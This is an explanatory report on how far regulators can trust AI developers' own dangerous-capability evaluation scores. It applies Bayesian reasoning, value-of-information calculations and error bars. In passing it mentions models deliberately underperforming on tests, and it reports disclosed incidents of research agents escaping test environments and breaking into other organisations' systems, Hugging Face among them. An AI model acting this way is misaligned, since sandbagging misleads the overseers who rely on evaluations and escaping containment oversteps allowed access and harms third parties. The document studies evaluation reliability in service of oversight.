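# How much weight a regulator can give an AI developer's own dangerous-capability results

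## What a developer claims when it reports a score below a danger threshold

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models run these evaluations before release, and often during training. They publish many of the results in a model report (also called a system card or model card), which describes a model's tests and safeguards. Companies often report that a model scored below the level they treat as dangerous, which means they need not add the protections they reserve for dangerous models. It is hard for a regulator to decide whether to rely on such a result, because the company chose the test, ran it, set the danger threshold and reported the score.

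Most of this testing falls into three domains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, has examples of each. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asked the model 322 questions about failed virology experiments and gave credit only when it picked every true statement from a list and no false ones. For cyberattack, OpenAI gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and recorded how far it got towards running its own code on the target. The third domain is automated AI research, where the worry is that models could speed up the development of their successors beyond anyone's ability to check them. OpenAI tested this by having the model look for 41 real bugs that had each taken up hours or days of its researchers' time.

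### How a score leads to protections

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets danger thresholds and commits the developer to certain steps when a model reaches them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a two-stage process. Developers first test whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they add safeguards, test whether those work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the model scores below the threshold, the process ends after the first stage, and nobody has to show that stronger safeguards would hold.

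OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

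GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which led to burdensome safeguards. OpenAI encrypted the model's saved copies, monitored every internal run in which the model used tools, and required an alignment test before internal use. It also paused any internal work that did not comply.

A fairly small group of organisations makes, checks and receives these claims:

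- OpenAI makes the GPT models and calls its safety framework the Preparedness Framework.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models and works under its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models and has a Frontier Safety Framework.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests models for biological misuse.
- Irregular, a security company, tests them for cyberattack.
- METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on their own and reviews some developers' risk reports.
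- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models with the developers' cooperation.
- The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- California has a frontier AI law of its own, with reporting duties for large developers.

### One claim, part by part

A below-threshold claim is a developer's statement that a named model scored under the danger threshold on a named evaluation. One of OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra concerns adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. Its protein shell, the capsid, can be altered in many ways, but only some altered capsids package genes well.

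Dyno Therapeutics developed a test in which the model receives 5,000 sequences with their measured packaging rates, a programming environment and web search. The model then predicts the rates for 1,100 more sequences. Its score is the Spearman rank correlation between its predictions and the laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the model ranked the sequences in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking had no correlation with the true one.

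| Part of the claim | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra |
| Test | AAV capsid packaging prediction |
| Score | 0.528 |
| Threshold | 0.600, an "indicative" figure that OpenAI adopted provisionally on expert advice |
| Conclusion | Astra need not be treated as Critical in biology and chemistry, but keeps its High safeguards |

For comparison, OpenAI reports scores of 0.288 for ESM-2, a freely available protein model, and 0.529 for its own earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. So Astra's score is about three quarters of the way from ESM-2's to the danger threshold, and no closer to the threshold than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

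OpenAI based its conclusion on four tests together. Astra scored below the threshold on all of them, and by wider margins on the other three than on AAV. For example, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 in predicting how mutations change a human protein, and 0.42 against 0.75 in predicting which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells. But all four tests are prediction exercises, and basing a decision about safeguards on them requires an argument beyond the scores themselves.

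Many below-threshold claims lack one of the five parts. OpenAI reported that Astra solved 78.05% of the research-debugging tasks and was still below the indicative threshold for High, but its text does not give the threshold. Anthropic sometimes reports a judgement with no decisive score. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model at CB-1, the company's level for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and below CB-2, the level for novel ones. Anthropic's stated reasons are that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and kept several of the weaknesses that had disqualified that model from CB-2. When Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2, the blogger thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed it.

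Test scores came to matter less in Anthropic's judgments about whether its models had reached the danger threshold for AI research. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes "rule-out" evaluations, which are early proxies for a threshold. If a model does badly on them, the developer can exclude the real danger without further work. Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the preset limits on the rule-out evaluations for AI research, so Anthropic relied on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily. None of them believed it could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic also admitted that confident rule-outs were getting harder. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that the determination for the next model, Opus 4.6, rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

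### The chain from score to safety

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an early account of the assumptions behind such claims. It describes the usual routine: list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do those tasks, and take action if it can. When the model fails the tasks, people infer that it lacks the dangerous ability. The paper argues that this inference is sound only if the evaluators have thought of all the relevant routes to harm, the proxies are good measures of the real ability, and the evaluators have drawn out what the model can do.

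Barnett and Thiergart did not list the more basic assumptions that the evaluator tested the right model and wrote down the right number. A regulator reading a company's report on its own product has to question those as well, and also the position of the line. That makes six statements, and a low score shows that a model is below the real danger level only if all of them are true:

1. The developer tested the model it names.
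2. The score is accurate.
3. The test drew out the model's ability.
4. The test stands for the real danger.
5. The threshold is in the right place.
6. The developer left out nothing relevant.

A model's name doesn't fully identify what was tested, because one name can cover many versions. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.5 from different points in training, including some "helpful-only" versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and counted the best score that any of them achieved. Results can differ greatly between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the successor to GPT-6 Astra. An early variant, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused to help on a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company sent an updated variant, also called GPT-6.2 Astra, that refused every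 such request.

Scores can also be wrong because of ordinary mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra report, OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. HealthBench does not test for dangerous abilities, but the tests that do also run on software and can be misconfigured.

A model that refuses to answer questions may score below a threshold even if it could have answered them. In the same report, Astra scored 63.33% on 60 questions about the hands-on knowledge needed at each stage of making a biological weapon, well under the threshold of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90.00%, above the threshold. OpenAI published both figures and cautiously went by the higher one. A developer that published only the raw score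 could have truthfully told a regulator that its model scored below the threshold. OpenAI also calls its results a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more ability.

It is harder to show that a test stands for the real danger. Barnett and Thiergart say that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If there is another way to do the dangerous task, failure at the proxy proves little. Ranking the shells, or capsids, of a gene-therapy virus is not weapon-making, but OpenAI treats it as a proxy for "some dual-use biological design capabilities". It may be a good proxy, but someone would have to argue that a model that cannot rank capsids could not help design a pathogen by some other route, and a correlation of 0.528 does not show this.

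Developers concede that their thresholds are partly guesswork. For each of its three new tests for the Critical level, OpenAI wrote that setting a threshold was difficult and that it had relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated ones for both automated AI research and novel weapons. An update may well be an improvement, but a regulator comparing this year's below-threshold result with last year's needs to know whether the threshold was the same.

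OpenAI's own threat modelling names five bottlenecks at the Critical level: creative ideation, novel design, wet-lab assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. However, all four tests behind its "not Critical" conclusion concern novel design. Those tests are enough only if nobody can get a new weapon without the model's help in designing it. An expert who can manage the design alone could still need the model's help with the later steps, which the tests don't cover.

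Barnett and Thiergart thought some of these gaps were harder to close than others. When the concern is misuse by people, evaluators can work with experts who know what an attacker would try, and can test a version of the model with fewer restrictions than any attacker will get. When the concern is a model acting on its own, they saw no clear way to justify the assumptions, because the model might find routes that no human had considered, or underperform on purpose. They proposed that regulators make developers publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review the justifications, and halt development where these fall short. The halt is the contentious part, since they acknowledged that many of the assumptions could not be well justified at the time. A regulator can still require developers to list their assumptions without adopting the halt.

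### Three verdicts

A regulator's conclusion should depend on which of the six statements fails. If the developer tested a different model or got the score wrong, the number is false. If the number is right but the test was too weak, irrelevant, badly calibrated or only one of several that mattered, the number is uninformative, because a dangerous model could easily have scored the same. The number supports the conclusion only when all six statements hold reasonably well.

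The Frontier Model Forum names a different kind of assessment for each verdict. Replication testing means running the evaluation again, which the Forum considers especially helpful when a result falls narrowly below a threshold. It requires a near-identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to obtain. In a methodology review, assessors check whether the test measures what the developer says it measures, but they cannot catch mistakes made while running it. In a holistic review, they follow the reasoning from the evidence to the safety conclusion and look for common errors, such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

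A regulator is most likely to overlook a score that is accurate but a poor measure of the model's capability, because the developer may have done nothing wrong. OpenAI has just retired a test in which the model had to find the one protein in five that binds to a target. Astra scored 0.0% against a threshold of 30%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI dropped the test partly because some interim versions of the model had inferred from the name of a software variable that each set had only one right answer. Astra's score may be accurate, but it is hard to read a stronger model's drop to zero as a measure of how little biology it knows. A regulator who checks only whether the score is accurate would have to accept it.

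### What the developer knows and what it stands to gain

The developer can tell which verdict fits far better than the regulator can, because it has the model, the transcripts, the runs it discarded and the tests it tried and dropped. OpenAI, for example, learned about the variable name by reading its own transcripts. The imbalance extends beyond test scores. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026), Holz discusses disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their research models had broken out of test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this, and points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

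A low score is also worth money to the developer. It spares the developer the encryption, the monitoring (which OpenAI says takes significant computing power for Astra), the restrictions on who may use the model, and perhaps a delay while competitors release theirs. This incentive can affect results even if no one cheats, because a team has less reason to try a better prompt when its first score is conveniently low than when it is inconveniently high.

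Developers do report unwelcome results. OpenAI declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Eleven weeks later, in a determination quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, where its predecessor had scored 78.05% and stayed below the threshold. Such admissions are easy to believe because they go against the developer's interests. A below-threshold claim has very little downside for the developer, and a regulator will receive much the same claim from a company with a harmless model as from one that did not test very thoroughly.

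## How much a favourable report should change a regulator's estimate

A below-threshold report should usually make a regulator less worried about the model. How much less depends on how often a dangerous model would have received the same report. The regulator learns a great deal if a dangerous model would almost never have received it, but nothing if the developer would have reported a low score whatever the model could do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change for cases between these extremes.

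### The weight of a report

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 20% chance of danger means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. When a below-threshold report arrives, the regulator divides these odds by the report's likelihood ratio:

*odds of danger after the report = odds of danger before it ÷ likelihood ratio*

*likelihood ratio = chance of a below-threshold report if the model is safe ÷ chance of a below-threshold report if it is dangerous*

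Here "dangerous" means the model has the ability the threshold represents, and "safe" means it does not. The likelihood ratio measures the weight of the report. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, and a ratio of 10 divides the odds of danger by ten.

The weight of a favourable (below-threshold) report is the chance that a safe model would get one, divided by the chance that a dangerous model would. The first chance usually matters little, because it is already close to 100% and can't rise much. The second could be almost anything, and halving it doubles the weight of the report.

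How often a test clears safe models matters if the test raises alarms about almost every model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research lab of the security vendor APIsec, compares two imaginary testing campaigns that both find harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous models. A clean result divides the odds of danger by nine if the campaign also finds harmful behaviour in 10% of safe models, but by only 1.5 if it finds it in 85% of them. If a developer publishes only its success rate against dangerous models, the regulator can't calculate how much a clean result should lower its estimate.

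Forensic scientists weigh an examiner's report in the same way. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, a study of fingerprint evidence, divides how often examiners declare a match when two prints come from the same source by how often they do so when the prints come from different sources. This ratio was about 500 for one group of examiners, but it would fall to 38.7 if they became more willing to declare a match, by about one standard deviation on the study's scale. The wording of their reports wouldn't change, so a court could not tell from a report how much weight to give it, and a regulator reading "below threshold" has the same problem.

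### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and don't describe any particular developer. A regulator starts with a 20% estimate that a model is dangerous. A safe model gets a below-threshold report 95% of the time. A dangerous model can escape in four ways:

- Sampling error (5%): the test has a limited number of questions, and the model happens to do badly on them.
- Weak elicitation (20%): the developer fails to draw out the model's best performance.
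- Selective disclosure (10%): the developer leaves out the runs or tests that would have shown the danger.
- Misstatement (5%): the published number is wrong, or belongs to a different version of the model, whether by accident or on purpose.

The report reveals the danger only if none of these happens. If the four are independent, the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 65%. The chance that the report misses the danger is therefore about 35%, and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.7. The odds of danger fall from 0.25 to 0.092, a probability of about 8.4%.

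It may help to imagine 1,000 such models, of which 200 are dangerous. Of the 800 safe ones, 760 get a favourable report. So do 70 of the dangerous ones. The regulator sees 830 favourable reports and can't tell them apart, and 70 out of 830 is 8.4%. (The 35% and the 8.4% are easy to confuse. 35% of dangerous models get a favourable report, while 8.4% of the models with favourable reports are dangerous.)

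It would be a bad mistake for a regulator to consider only sampling error. The regulator would then put the escape chance at 5% and the likelihood ratio at 19, and conclude that the chance of danger was 1.3%. The mistake is tempting because sampling error is the only one of the four that the developer can calculate from the test results alone.

An unfavourable report would change the regulator's estimate much more, which is why admissions are easier to believe than denials. Dangerous models get an unfavourable report 65% of the time and safe models 5% of the time, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 13 and raises the estimate from 20% to 76%.

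The example also gives a rough idea of where effort would do most good:

| Route | Assumed chance | Estimate of danger if the developer closed this route alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 5% | 7.7% |
| Weak elicitation | 20% | 4.7% |
| Selective disclosure | 10% | 6.8% |
| Misstatement | 5% | 7.7% |

A test with an unlimited number of questions would barely change the regulator's estimate, because a dangerous model could still escape detection in the other three ways. The order of the rows depends on the assumed numbers, and evidence about the real size of each part might change it. Whatever the numbers, though, ruling out an unlikely way of escaping detection does little while a likely one remains.

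Two of the assumptions can be relaxed. The first is that the four routes are independent. A team in a hurry might both prompt the model badly and leave out awkward results, so the routes would overlap and fewer dangerous models would get a favourable report. The chance of a dangerous model getting one would be 20% with complete overlap and 40% with no overlap. The estimate of danger would range from 5.0% to 9.5%, so the assumption matters, but not hugely.

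The other is that the test measures the right thing. The four routes don't cover the possibility that the test is a poor measure of the real danger, or that the threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose there is a further 20% chance that a dangerous model scores low because the test has little to do with the danger. The escape chance then rises to 48% and the estimate to 11.2%.

### What an independent check is worth

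Suppose an outside body now checks the developer's result. It catches 80% of the dangerous models that got a favourable report and never flags a safe one. Of the 70 dangerous models with favourable reports, 14 also pass this check, along with 760 safe ones. Among models that pass, the estimated probability of being dangerous is 14 out of 774, or about 1.8%.

To work out how much the check is worth, the regulator needs to estimate the harm a wrong decision would do. Suppose approving a dangerous model does 1,000 units of harm, approving a safe one does none, and withholding approval does 50 either way. The expected harm from approval is then 1,000 times the probability that the model is dangerous, which is less than the harm from withholding approval only when that probability is below 5%.

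After the developer's report alone, the estimate is 8.4%. Approving would cost 84 units on average, so the regulator withholds approval and pays 50. With the check, there are two ways to lose:

- There is a 6.8% chance that the check finds a danger. The regulator withholds approval at a cost of 50, which adds 3.4 units on average.
- There is a 1.7% chance that the model is dangerous and passes anyway. The regulator approves it at a cost of 1,000, which adds 16.9 units.

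The check reduces the total from 50 units to about 20, so it is worth up to about 30 units to the regulator. If it also wrongly flagged 10% of safe models, it would be worth about 25.

Decision theorists call this the value of information. A check has value only through the decisions it might change, and an accurate check that can't change the decision is worth nothing (at least for that decision). This makes its price depend heavily on what the regulator believed at the start:

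| Estimate before the report | After the report | After the model also passes the check | Decision on the report alone | Worth of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 0.4% | Approve | 14 units |
| 10% | 3.9% | 0.8% | Approve | 30 units |
| 20% | 8.4% | 1.8% | Withhold | 30 units |
| 40% | 19.7% | 4.7% | Withhold | 3 units |
| 50% | 26.9% | 6.9% | Withhold | Nothing |

The check is most valuable, at 38 units, to a regulator whose estimate is exactly on the 5% line after the report, which happens when the starting estimate is about 12.5%. A regulator with a starting estimate above about 42% would withhold approval even if the model passed, so the check would have no value.

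Higher stakes can have the same effect. If approving a dangerous model does 2,000 units of harm, the check is worth only 13 units. If it does more than about 2,760, the check is worthless, because a 1.8% probability of danger is then too high to justify approval. Very high stakes make a check valuable only if it is very good, though I think many people would expect them to make any check worth more. At 10,000 units of harm, a check would have to catch about 95% of the escaped models to make any difference.

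Kaur derives a similar rule for deciding in advance how much evidence to demand. The evidence must divide the odds of danger by at least the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the harm from releasing an unsafe model to the harm from an unnecessary delay. (Kaur counts the harm from delay only when the model was safe, which makes the threshold 4.8% rather than 5%.) In the example, the required factor is 20 × 0.25, or 5. The developer's report supplies a factor of 2.7, which isn't enough, but the check supplies another factor of 5, bringing the total to almost 14. In Kaur's own example, the starting odds are even and an unsafe release is a hundred times as harmful as a delay, so the evidence must divide the odds by 100.

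Engineers have used the same reasoning to choose tests one at a time. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2017 paper, starts from a belief about how often a system causes hazardous events, updates it as results come in, and derives a policy for further testing from the updated belief. A regulator could similarly order a cheap check first, then an expensive one only if the first left its estimate near its decision threshold.

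### Checks that repeat the developer's mistakes

The 80% figure assumes that the check works equally well whatever caused the developer's test to miss a dangerous capability, but often it won't. For example, the outside body may borrow the developer's harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. If the model did badly in the developer's test because the harness was poor, the model will do badly again.

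Of the 70 dangerous models that escaped, 40 did so at least partly through weak elicitation. If the check catches none of these and 80% of the other 30, it catches 24 and misses 46. A model that passes then has a 5.7% chance of being dangerous. That is above the 5% threshold, so the regulator withholds approval whatever the check finds, and the check's value falls from 30 units to zero. If the outside body improves the harness enough to catch 40% of the weakly elicited models, the check is worth about 11 units. With these numbers, any check has to catch more than 43% of the escaped models to have any value.

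Software reliability researchers worked on this problem well before AI evaluations existed. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an expert who must decide whether a safety system fails less than once in a thousand demands. The expert can draw on many test runs, with an "oracle" judging whether each output is correct, and on a mathematical proof that the software matches its specification. In one plausible case, adding the proof to the test results cut the expert's doubt by two-thirds.

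However, the two arguments can fail together. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is more likely to be wrong too, so the combined confidence is lower than if the doubts were independent. Littlewood and Wright point out that independence has proved "extremely elusive" in work on redundant software. If arguments are like software in this respect, two arguments that each deserve 90% confidence together deserve less than 99%.

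They also found that a second, entirely favourable argument can leave the expert less confident than the original argument did alone. They don't claim that this happens with real experts and real systems, but it isn't absurd, because perfect results can come from a broken test as well as from a good system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a 2022 paper, finds a related effect for an assessor who always takes the most cautious view the evidence allows. When the earlier evidence is weak, each further success can make this assessor more doubtful, because the successes also fit a system that is not quite good enough.

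Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2026), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, note that people usually draw a safety argument as a tree, and that a tree doesn't show how one factor can undermine several branches. This makes it easy to miss mistakes shared by the developer's test and the check on it, so a regulator should ask for a list of everything the two had in common, such as the harness, the questions, the model version and the list of ways the model might cause harm.

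How much a check catches also depends on the checkers' access and resources. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied their access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make and their computing power. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive in a task where the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or swapped in its answer to a different one. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, more data and computing power helped more than access did.

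Both experiments used small classifiers, and neither tested for dangerous capabilities, so it is unclear how far the results apply to tests that do. But they suggest that checking for misstatement and checking for sampling error have different requirements, and that more queries won't always make up for a lack of access to the model's internals.

Some real checks probably have a catch rate below 80%. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

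### Disputed starting points and unmeasured inputs

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the starting estimate. One expert may say 10% and another 40%, with no decisive evidence for either. In the example, the developer's report alone would be enough for the first expert to approve the model, but not for the second.

Reliability engineers have a method for this, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend. The method then updates every starting belief that fits those statements and takes the most pessimistic result, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives two reasons for the method: assessors find it hard to state a starting belief that captures exactly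 what they think, and the method prevents dangerously optimistic claims.

Suppose the regulator can justify only a range of 10% to 40% for the starting chance of danger. After the developer's report, the chance could still be as high as 19.7%, so the regulator withholds approval. After a successful independent check, it is at most 4.7%, so the regulator approves. I think the best argument for independent checks when the starting estimate is in dispute is that a good enough check can lead both experts to the same decision, even though they still disagree about the probability.

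But a starting estimate that is cautious for one decision can be reckless for another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 study of autonomous vehicles, warns that no starting belief is the worst case for every purpose, and that reusing one for a purpose it doesn't suit leads to unjustified optimism. In the table above, a starting estimate of 40% is the cautious choice when deciding whether to approve, but it makes the check look worth only 3 units. A regulator that used it to set the budget for checks would buy too few of them.

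The escape chance is just as hard to estimate and matters as much. If it could be as high as 60%, a starting estimate of 40% gives a worst case of 7.8% after a successful check, and the regulator can't approve after all.

A developer can measure part of the escape chance with a positive control, which Kaur recommends. This means running the same test on a model known to have the dangerous ability and counting how often the test detects it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the detection rate, and without it "a null result cannot be weighed at all". That's a little strong, since a regulator can still put bounds on the rate, but requiring developers to publish it would take little effort. A positive control will make the test look too good if the new model deliberately underperforms and the reference model doesn't. It also doesn't measure the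 risk of selective disclosure or misstatement, for which a regulator has to rely on what outside checks have found in the past.

A more detailed calculation still involves guesswork. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify their confidence in a small part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and to be 95% confident in all seven together, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each. They doubted that anyone could be that confident about uncertain future events. Similarly, a regulator who is 90% sure of each of the six statements that connect a score to safety is only 53% sure of all six, if the statements are independent.

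Barrett and colleagues still thought the exercise was worthwhile, because looking for the numbers exposes weak points in the argument. They recommended that people outside the company do some of this work. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, are more hopeful about the numbers. They propose Bayesian networks, which link many uncertain quantities and update them all as evidence arrives. Evaluation results would supply some of the inputs, alongside information about attackers and their targets, and they use AI-assisted phishing as a worked example. Such a network would show a regulator which guesses matter most, but building it requires more guesses.

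So the likelihood ratio of 2.7 is only approximate. The formula is more useful for working out which escape route is the largest, whether a proposed check could change the decision, and how wrong the starting estimate would have to be to change the answer.

### Who should bear the doubt

Some people argue that a regulator shouldn't have to estimate how dangerous a model is from its developer's reports, and that the developer should have to prove the model is safe. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, argue that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that they keep certain risks below limits that a regulator sets. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also places this responsibility on developers, and suggests that they might then compete to make the best case for their products. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI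 Models* (2022) goes further and calls on regulators to presume that large models break the rules until their developers prove otherwise, partly because civil society often lacks the money, time, expertise and data to prove violations.

Critics of dangerous-capability evaluations say that the evaluations reverse the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about almost everything else, including how to make advanced systems safe. Given this uncertainty, the critics think companies should have to stop until they can show that their work won't kill everyone. An evaluation regime instead lets companies carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. Proving danger then falls to charities and government bodies, which depend on the companies for access.

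Defenders of evaluations reply that the burden of proof was already on the public. Where there is no law on AI, companies can release what they like, and anyone who wants a law has to persuade legislators to pass one. They compare AI with medicines. American drug companies didn't have to prove that their products worked until a 1962 law, which followed a public disaster and decades of weaker regulation. A law that required AI developers to prove safety would need people who could tell a good proof from a bad one, and evaluators are acquiring that skill now. Critics answer that evaluations take money and attention away from the campaign for such a law. The two sides disagree about whether evaluations make strict regulation more likely, a political question that no formula for weighing reports will settle.

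The formula does help with another part of the dispute, the burden of proof, because it shows how the starting estimate and the stakes together determine who has to prove what in a particular case. In the worked example, the developer bears the burden. The starting estimate is 20%, so without evidence the regulator withholds approval, and the developer has to produce evidence strong enough to divide the odds of danger by about five. If the starting estimate were 4%, the regulator would approve the model without any report, and anyone who wanted to stop it would have to produce evidence of danger.

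Someone who thinks a wrong approval could lead to extinction might put the harm at a million units rather than a thousand. Approval would then require a probability of danger below 0.005%, and neither the developer's report nor the check lowers it nearly that far. At those stakes, the formula supports the critics. Someone who rejects their conclusion has to argue that the stakes or the starting risk are lower, or that much stronger evidence is available.

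A regulator can also assume a pessimistic figure for each input the developer hasn't measured. If the regulator assumed a 50% chance of weak elicitation instead of 20%, its estimate after the report would be 13.5% instead of 8.4%. A developer that wanted the lower estimate would have to show that its elicitation was good.

*Safety cases for frontier AI*, a set of proposals from 2024, describes a more formal way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, based partly on test results, that a system is safe enough. Early safety cases could simply spell out the arguments that model reports leave implicit. As models become more capable, safety cases may need more rigorous risk analysis and evidence that outsiders have validated.

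Developers have sometimes accepted the burden voluntarily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that they were needed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the relevant threshold. In both cases the company decided how much doubt justified the extra protections. A regulator that wants doubt to count against every developer would have to set that level itself and say in advance what it will assume about anything a developer doesn't measure.

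## What a score below the line can show

A score below the danger threshold can mislead a regulator even if the developer is honest, tests the right model and runs the test competently. The test may have too few questions, the scoring rules may have produced the low score, some of the tasks may be impossible, or the whole test may have little to do with the danger. A longer test solves the first problem, but the others require someone to examine the test closely.

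### Sampling error and the upper limit

A test contains only a few of the questions that someone could have asked. A model that scores 40% on 50 questions might score 34% or 46% on another 50 of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to handle this for language models. He treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, and the score as an estimate of the model's true success rate on the whole pool. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is:

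*standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)*

Miller recommends publishing the standard error beside every score. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. But a regulator checking a below-threshold claim is only concerned that the true rate may be higher than the score, so it needs just the upper confidence limit, which is roughly the highest true rate that fits the result. For a one-sided 95% limit, the regulator adds 1.645 standard errors to the score.

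Suppose the threshold is 50% and the model scores 40%. On 50 questions, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points and the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is about 51%, so the result doesn't rule out a model above the threshold. On 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 points and the upper limit is about 46%, which supports the claim that the model is below the threshold. If the developer reports only the 40% score, the regulator can't tell which case applies.

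If the regulator accepts a model only when the upper limit is below the threshold, a model whose true rate is at the threshold will get through at most about 5% of the time. This rule is one way to get the 5% chance of sampling error assumed in the earlier worked example. If the regulator compares only the score with the threshold, the same model will get through about half the time, however long the test is.

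The formula works badly when a model fails every task, because it gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that the true success rate is certainly zero. A better method is to find the true success rate that would still produce that many failures in a row 5% of the time. For ten tasks, this means solving (1 − rate)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives about 26%. A model that fails all ten tasks might therefore succeed at a quarter of similar ones. If it fails 100 out of 100, the upper limit is about 3%.

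Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the standard formula on simulated evaluations where they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For 20 correct answers out of 50, the upper limit is about 52% with a Wilson interval and about 53% with an older exact method.

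Many dangerous-capability tests are small. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on OpenAI's research-debugging test, which corresponds to solving 32 of the 41 bugs. The upper confidence limit for that score is about 88%. OpenAI's text doesn't give the threshold, so a reader can't tell whether the limit is below it.

### Related questions and repeated attempts

These calculations assume that the questions are unrelated, but test writers often produce several about the same laboratory protocol or piece of software. A model that misunderstands the protocol will probably get all of them wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller's correction increases the standard error according to how strongly the scores within each group are correlated. It tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on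 another. If it tripled the standard error on the 200-question test above, the upper limit would rise from 46% to 57%, and the result would no longer support the developer's claim.

Astra's correlation on the gene-therapy virus test was 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600. If the 1,100 sequences were separate questions, the upper confidence limit would be about 0.56, still below the threshold. But Astra had to find one method of predicting packaging rates and apply it to every sequence, so in one sense it did a single task. It might have found a better method on another attempt. A regulator would want to see how much the correlation varied between attempts, which can't be estimated from the number of sequences.

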